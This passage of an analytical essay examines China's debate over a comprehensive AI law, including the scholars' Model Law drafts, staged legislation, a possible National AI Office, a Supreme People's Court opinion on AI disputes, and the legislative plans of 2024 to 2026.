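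Tax relief costs victims much less. Zhou Hui writes that version 2.0 proposes tax credits and similar benefits for developers and providers that invest in AI safety. The law firm bulletin *AI View April 2024* (Simmons & Simmons, 2024) also mentions credits for research and development. Taxpayers would bear the cost, and the safety spending might prevent some harm. But a credit is worth little to a start-up that owes no tax, unless it can claim the credit as cash or save it for later years.

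Version 3.0 offers small and medium-sized firms tax incentives, third-party evaluation systems and incentives for open-source work. Cheng also wanted to simplify filing for these firms, because rules that treat all companies alike can favour large ones. Simpler filing is riskier than financial help, since a small company's insulin app can injure a patient as badly as a large company's.

Version 3.0 also introduces protection for whistleblowers, which would help victims as well as employees. An engineer who knew that a company had skipped its safety tests could report it with less fear of losing their job. An injured patient would be unlikely to discover this alone, but might need evidence of the skipped tests to win compensation under a rule like Article 66 of version 1.0.

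## Should China put its AI rules in one statute?

China could adopt most of these rules without passing a law like the Model Law. Permits could go into a State Council regulation, copyright exceptions into the Copyright Law, and rules for self-driving cars into traffic law. Few scholars in this debate oppose an AI statute outright, but they disagree about when the legislature should pass one, how much it should contain, and whether a new regulator should enforce it.

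### The drafters' case

In the collection by Yang and colleagues, Zhou Hui writes that the low legal rank of the existing rules limits both what they cover and what regulators can do under them. A statute could set clear legal limits for everyone who develops, provides or uses AI, and companies could predict what regulators would ask of them. Wang Jun's argument that clear duties build consumers' trust also supports a statute.

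Copyright is an example of the problem. The 2023 rules on generative AI forbid companies to infringe intellectual property rights when they train models. Zeng Lin, a lawyer in Hangzhou, explained in Procuratorate Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026) that because these are departmental rules, a court can use them to judge how much care a company should have taken, but not as the direct basis for finding that it infringed copyright. Some Chinese publishers now print a warning against AI training in their books, but a publisher that sues has to rely on the Copyright Law, which has no provision on training.

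Zeng's remedy, though, was to revise the Copyright Law and have the courts issue guidance. A rule's low legal rank is a reason to move it into a statute, but not necessarily an AI statute. To justify a single law, Zhou Hui also needs to argue that scattered rules lead several agencies to supervise the same company and that AI raises problems that cut across industries. By 2025, Zhou and colleagues were presenting version 3.0 as a shift from sectoral or reactive rules to a comprehensive law that anticipates problems.

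### Legislating in stages

Wang and colleagues call the Model Law centralised and precautionary, and prefer to legislate in stages. "Precautionary" fits the permit system better than the filing system. The stages would overlap:

- courts and agencies would interpret existing law to deal with specific problems
- regional governments would test rules on a small scale, and national drafters would use the results
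- lawmakers would pass short, targeted laws for urgent needs while gradually preparing a comprehensive one

This is compatible with the five scholars' own work on version 3.0 if the Model Law describes where China should end up and the stages describe how to get there, but the paper does not say so explicitly.

Self-driving cars are the paper's best evidence. Beijing issued the first local rules on road tests in December 2017, and three ministries followed with national ones in April 2018. Shenzhen passed the first local legislation for such cars in 2022, and a national pilot programme began in November 2023. On 25 August 2026 the national legislature received a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law with rules for self-driving cars, as People's Daily reported in *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议审议多部法律草案和报告* (2026). Lawmakers could draw on years of experience by then, but the bill came almost nine years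 after the first local rules.

The paper's other case, robo-advisers, is less encouraging. These programs manage people's investments, and regulators at first made them easy to offer. The industry grew quickly and then struggled, and by mid-2022 many banks had stopped offering them. Wang and colleagues themselves blame this partly on weak early oversight.

Zhi Zhenfeng, who works at the same CASS institute as Zhou Hui, also wants sector rules first and a single AI law once conditions are ripe. In an interview for Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), Zhi argued that AI's uses are so varied that a law covering all of them could end up as a set of empty principles. Meanwhile, lawmakers would learn what works from court cases and local experiments.

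Yet Zhi also wants to give the rules on algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment a higher legal rank when the time is right, and lists this among the priorities for the next three to five years. This concedes much of Zhou Hui's argument about rank. The hope for local experiments also depends on cities and provinces trying something new. Guangdong was collecting comments on a provincial AI regulation in September 2026, according to Southcn's *构建人工智能发展制度框架 广东这份法规等你提意见* (2026). If the regulation mostly repeats national rules, as Wang and colleagues found earlier local texts did, lawmakers will learn little from it.

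### A short general law, or a digital code

In the collection by Yang and colleagues, Cheng Ying recommends a short general AI law with broad provisions. Separate laws would settle matters such as road tests for self-driving cars and liability for medical AI. Among other things, the general law would set up a single system of assessment and review to replace the overlapping ones that companies complain about.

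Zheng Zhifeng, a law professor in Chongqing, offers the fullest version of this design. The general law would write down what China has learned from ethics guidance, local pilots and industry disputes. It would deliberately leave gaps where scholars still disagree, for example on property rights in data. Two groups of laws would fill those gaps, one covering the components of AI (data, algorithms and computing power) and the other covering particular uses. Clauses that defer to other laws would connect the laws in this system.

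In the case of the insulin app, the advantage is that lawmakers could decide who pays for a wrong dose in a law on medical AI, with doctors and hospitals in mind, instead of writing one rule for both medical apps and hiring tools. But such laws might take years to pass, and until the medical one did, the patient would have only the general law's principles to rely on.

Zhou Hui is closer to this view than the Model Law's length suggests. Zhou also thinks that where nobody can yet reach a conclusion, the law should state a principle and leave room to settle the matter later. But the Model Law has grown from 73 articles in version 1.0 to at least 90 in version 3.0.

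Some scholars would instead place AI in a digital code (数字法典), together with data, personal information and online platforms. A code could use one set of roles and definitions throughout, which would help a company that is both an AI provider and a handler of health data. But it would probably take much longer to write than a single AI law. China's leaders decided in October 2014 to compile a civil code, and the legislature didn't pass it until May 2020, even though the drafters could build on decades of civil statutes. Zheng notes that even the Civil Code had to leave a great deal open.

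### Which rules need a statute?

The model law's permit system, based on a negative list, would not require a statute. Article 14 of China's Administrative Licensing Law allows permits to be created by statute or, where no statute exists, by State Council regulation. Article 17 prevents ministries and agencies from creating permits. The State Council could therefore introduce a negative list without the legislature, but the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) could not. This may help explain why the CAC's current rules refer to filing and assessment instead of permits.

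A regulation would also be quicker than a statute, because the State Council can issue it without a vote in the legislature. It could carry heavy fines, whereas ministries can set only limited ones. It could also cover part of the copyright problem, since Article 24 of the Copyright Law lets State Council regulations add cases of fair use.

Compensation is different because, under Article 1165 of the Civil Code, courts presume that a defendant was at fault only where a statute requires it. The reversed burden of proof in version 1.0 would therefore need a statute, though lawmakers could add it to an existing one.

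The courts have meanwhile answered many questions about AI without a new law. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published an opinion of 24 articles on AI disputes, described in the Beijing News commentary *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (2026). Under the opinion, a company cannot avoid liability for copyright infringement on the grounds that AI made the content, and its responsibility depends on how much control it had. Generative AI services must act once a rights holder notifies them of an infringement, but they do not have to check every output in advance. People can ask a court for an order to stop deepfakes that would do them irreparable harm.

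If a company refuses without good reason to hand over records it controls, the opinion also allows the court to accept the other side's claim that the records would have counted against the company. This could help the patient with the wrong insulin dose more than version 1.0's reversed burden of proof, which applies only if the company has failed in its duties.

These rules mostly apply after something has gone wrong. A court opinion cannot make a developer test a model before release or report incidents to a regulator. The drafters therefore have a stronger case for new legislation on prevention than on compensation, but a State Council regulation could provide much of the prevention.

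### Would a National AI Office end turf conflicts?

The drafters want a single AI regulator so that companies do not face "nine dragons governing the water" (九龙治水), a phrase for several agencies claiming authority over the same thing. In the DigiChina forum, Mingli Shi compared this hope with what happened in privacy law. Zhou Hanhua and other scholars had called for a dedicated data protection agency, but the Personal Information Protection Law made the CAC the coordinator, and supervision remained split among the CAC, the market regulator, the industry and police ministries, and others.

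Shi concluded that a National AI Office would need explicit powers to investigate, make rules and enforce them, and that lawmakers would also have to limit the powers of existing agencies. The privacy case shows that a statute can name a coordinator without ending the overlap among agencies, but it is not evidence that a new office would fail, since China never created one.

Version 1.0 would let the Office grant permits and punish companies, as well as coordinate. Taking powers away from other agencies would be harder. The health authorities would presumably still supervise the insulin app as a medical product, so its maker might end up with one more regulator.

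Qiheng Chen raised a more basic difficulty in the same forum. Agencies already have authority over competition, privacy and the industries that use AI. To set the limits of a new regulator's power, lawmakers would have to identify the harms that existing laws cannot deal with.

The Supreme People's Court's opinion suggests that deepfakes, false output and unfair pricing do not belong on that list, at least where victims can sue. Foundation models are a better candidate because one model may end up in hospitals, banks and cars, and no agency responsible for a single industry can see all of its effects. Cheng, in the collection by Yang and colleagues, cites a British government paper that made this point in support of stronger central coordination. But Cheng would not fix the institutions yet and wants the law to leave room for reorganisation. An office limited to foundation models and a few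 other cross-cutting risks would fit Chen's test better than one responsible for all AI.

### Is it too early?

Several experts interviewed by Procuratorate Daily described the timing problem as a Collingridge dilemma, after the British scholar David Collingridge: a technology is fairly easy to control early on, when nobody knows what harm it will do, but much harder to control by the time the harm is clear. The newspaper reported an early consensus among scholars that China should neither expect to pass one all-embracing law in a single step nor let the technology develop unchecked.

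Zhi advises waiting until lawmakers understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how the existing rules work. These are reasonable things to want to know, but Zhi gives no way to tell when lawmakers know enough. If AI keeps changing as fast as it has in 2026, they might never feel that they know enough.

A law passed early may be wrong and hard to correct. The Cybersecurity Law, passed in 2016, went nine years before its first amendment. Supporters of early legislation have proposed three ways to make an AI law more flexible.

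One is the regulatory sandbox, in which a company tries out a product under supervision while the regulator relaxes certain rules. Both Cheng and Zhi favour sandboxes. Cheng points to the EU's AI Act, which lets companies in a sandbox train AI on personal data lawfully collected for another purpose, without asking users again. A sandbox can show that a rule is unnecessary before it holds back a whole industry, but it can reveal little about harms that appear only when millions of people use a product.

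Zhou Hui's essay on version 2.0 proposes "AI special zones", cities with more freedom to make their own AI rules as long as they preserve the unity of national law. Shenzhen's law on self-driving cars is an encouraging precedent, but an online model is harder to keep within a city's limits than a car. If one city relaxed its rules for chatbots, people elsewhere in China could bear the risks without having had any say.

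The policy reviews in version 3.0 address the problem of outdated law most directly, but a review does not change a statute, and the legislature might take years to act on it. The negative list may be the most useful tool for this, because the regulator could revise it without going back to the legislature. That supports Cheng's preference for a short statute, with the details in rules that officials can change quickly.

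### What lawmakers have done since 2024

The State Council listed the AI bill again in its 2024 plan but, as in 2023, committed only to preparing to submit the draft to the legislature. *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), by the law firm Akin, said the draft would be submitted that year, but no bill followed. The Standing Committee's 2024 plan was vaguer. Wang and colleagues note that it referred to "projects" on the healthy development of AI, without naming a law.

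In 2025 the State Council's plan no longer listed an AI bill and mentioned only legislative work on AI's healthy development. That October the Standing Committee instead amended an existing statute, the Cybersecurity Law, with effect from 1 January 2026. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the new provisions cover support for basic research, algorithms and infrastructure, as well as ethical standards and safety oversight. They bring AI governance into a national statute but include nothing like the Model Law's permits or detailed duties.

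The language became stronger in 2026. In May the State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive legislation" on AI's healthy development, Legal Daily reported. The Standing Committee was more cautious. It asked the relevant bodies to continue research and drafting, but left open whether it would consider a bill. On 31 July a spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, promised faster progress on the "Artificial Intelligence Law" by name, according to IT Home's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026).

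Wang Ruomeng, an official at the same agency, gave more detail on 3 November, as reported in Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Wang said China would speed up "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation to provide the main structure. It would also improve its laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. This closely resembles the design Zheng set out in 2024, with a general law at the centre and laws on AI's inputs and uses around it.

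The resemblance is only in outline. Wang Ruomeng did not say whether the law would require permits or create a new regulator. The Chinese word for "legislation" (立法) can also cover a group of laws and regulations, though the July statement makes a single statute more likely. No official draft seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

### How much an expert draft can influence the law

Wang and colleagues write that experts substantially shaped the Personal Information Protection Law, and cite an interview with Zhou Hanhua. DigiChina, which published that interview, points instead to how little of the 2005 draft survived. Both accounts could be right, because scholars can influence a law as advisers for many years after their draft is forgotten.

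The Model Law has had less time to go out of date, and its exemption for free, open-source code modules may already have had some effect. Even without an AI statute, the Supreme People's Court's opinion of September 2026 lets courts exempt the developers of such modules from liability for harm on almost the same conditions as in version 3.0 of the Model Law. The court may have borrowed the idea from the drafters, or both may have taken it from elsewhere.
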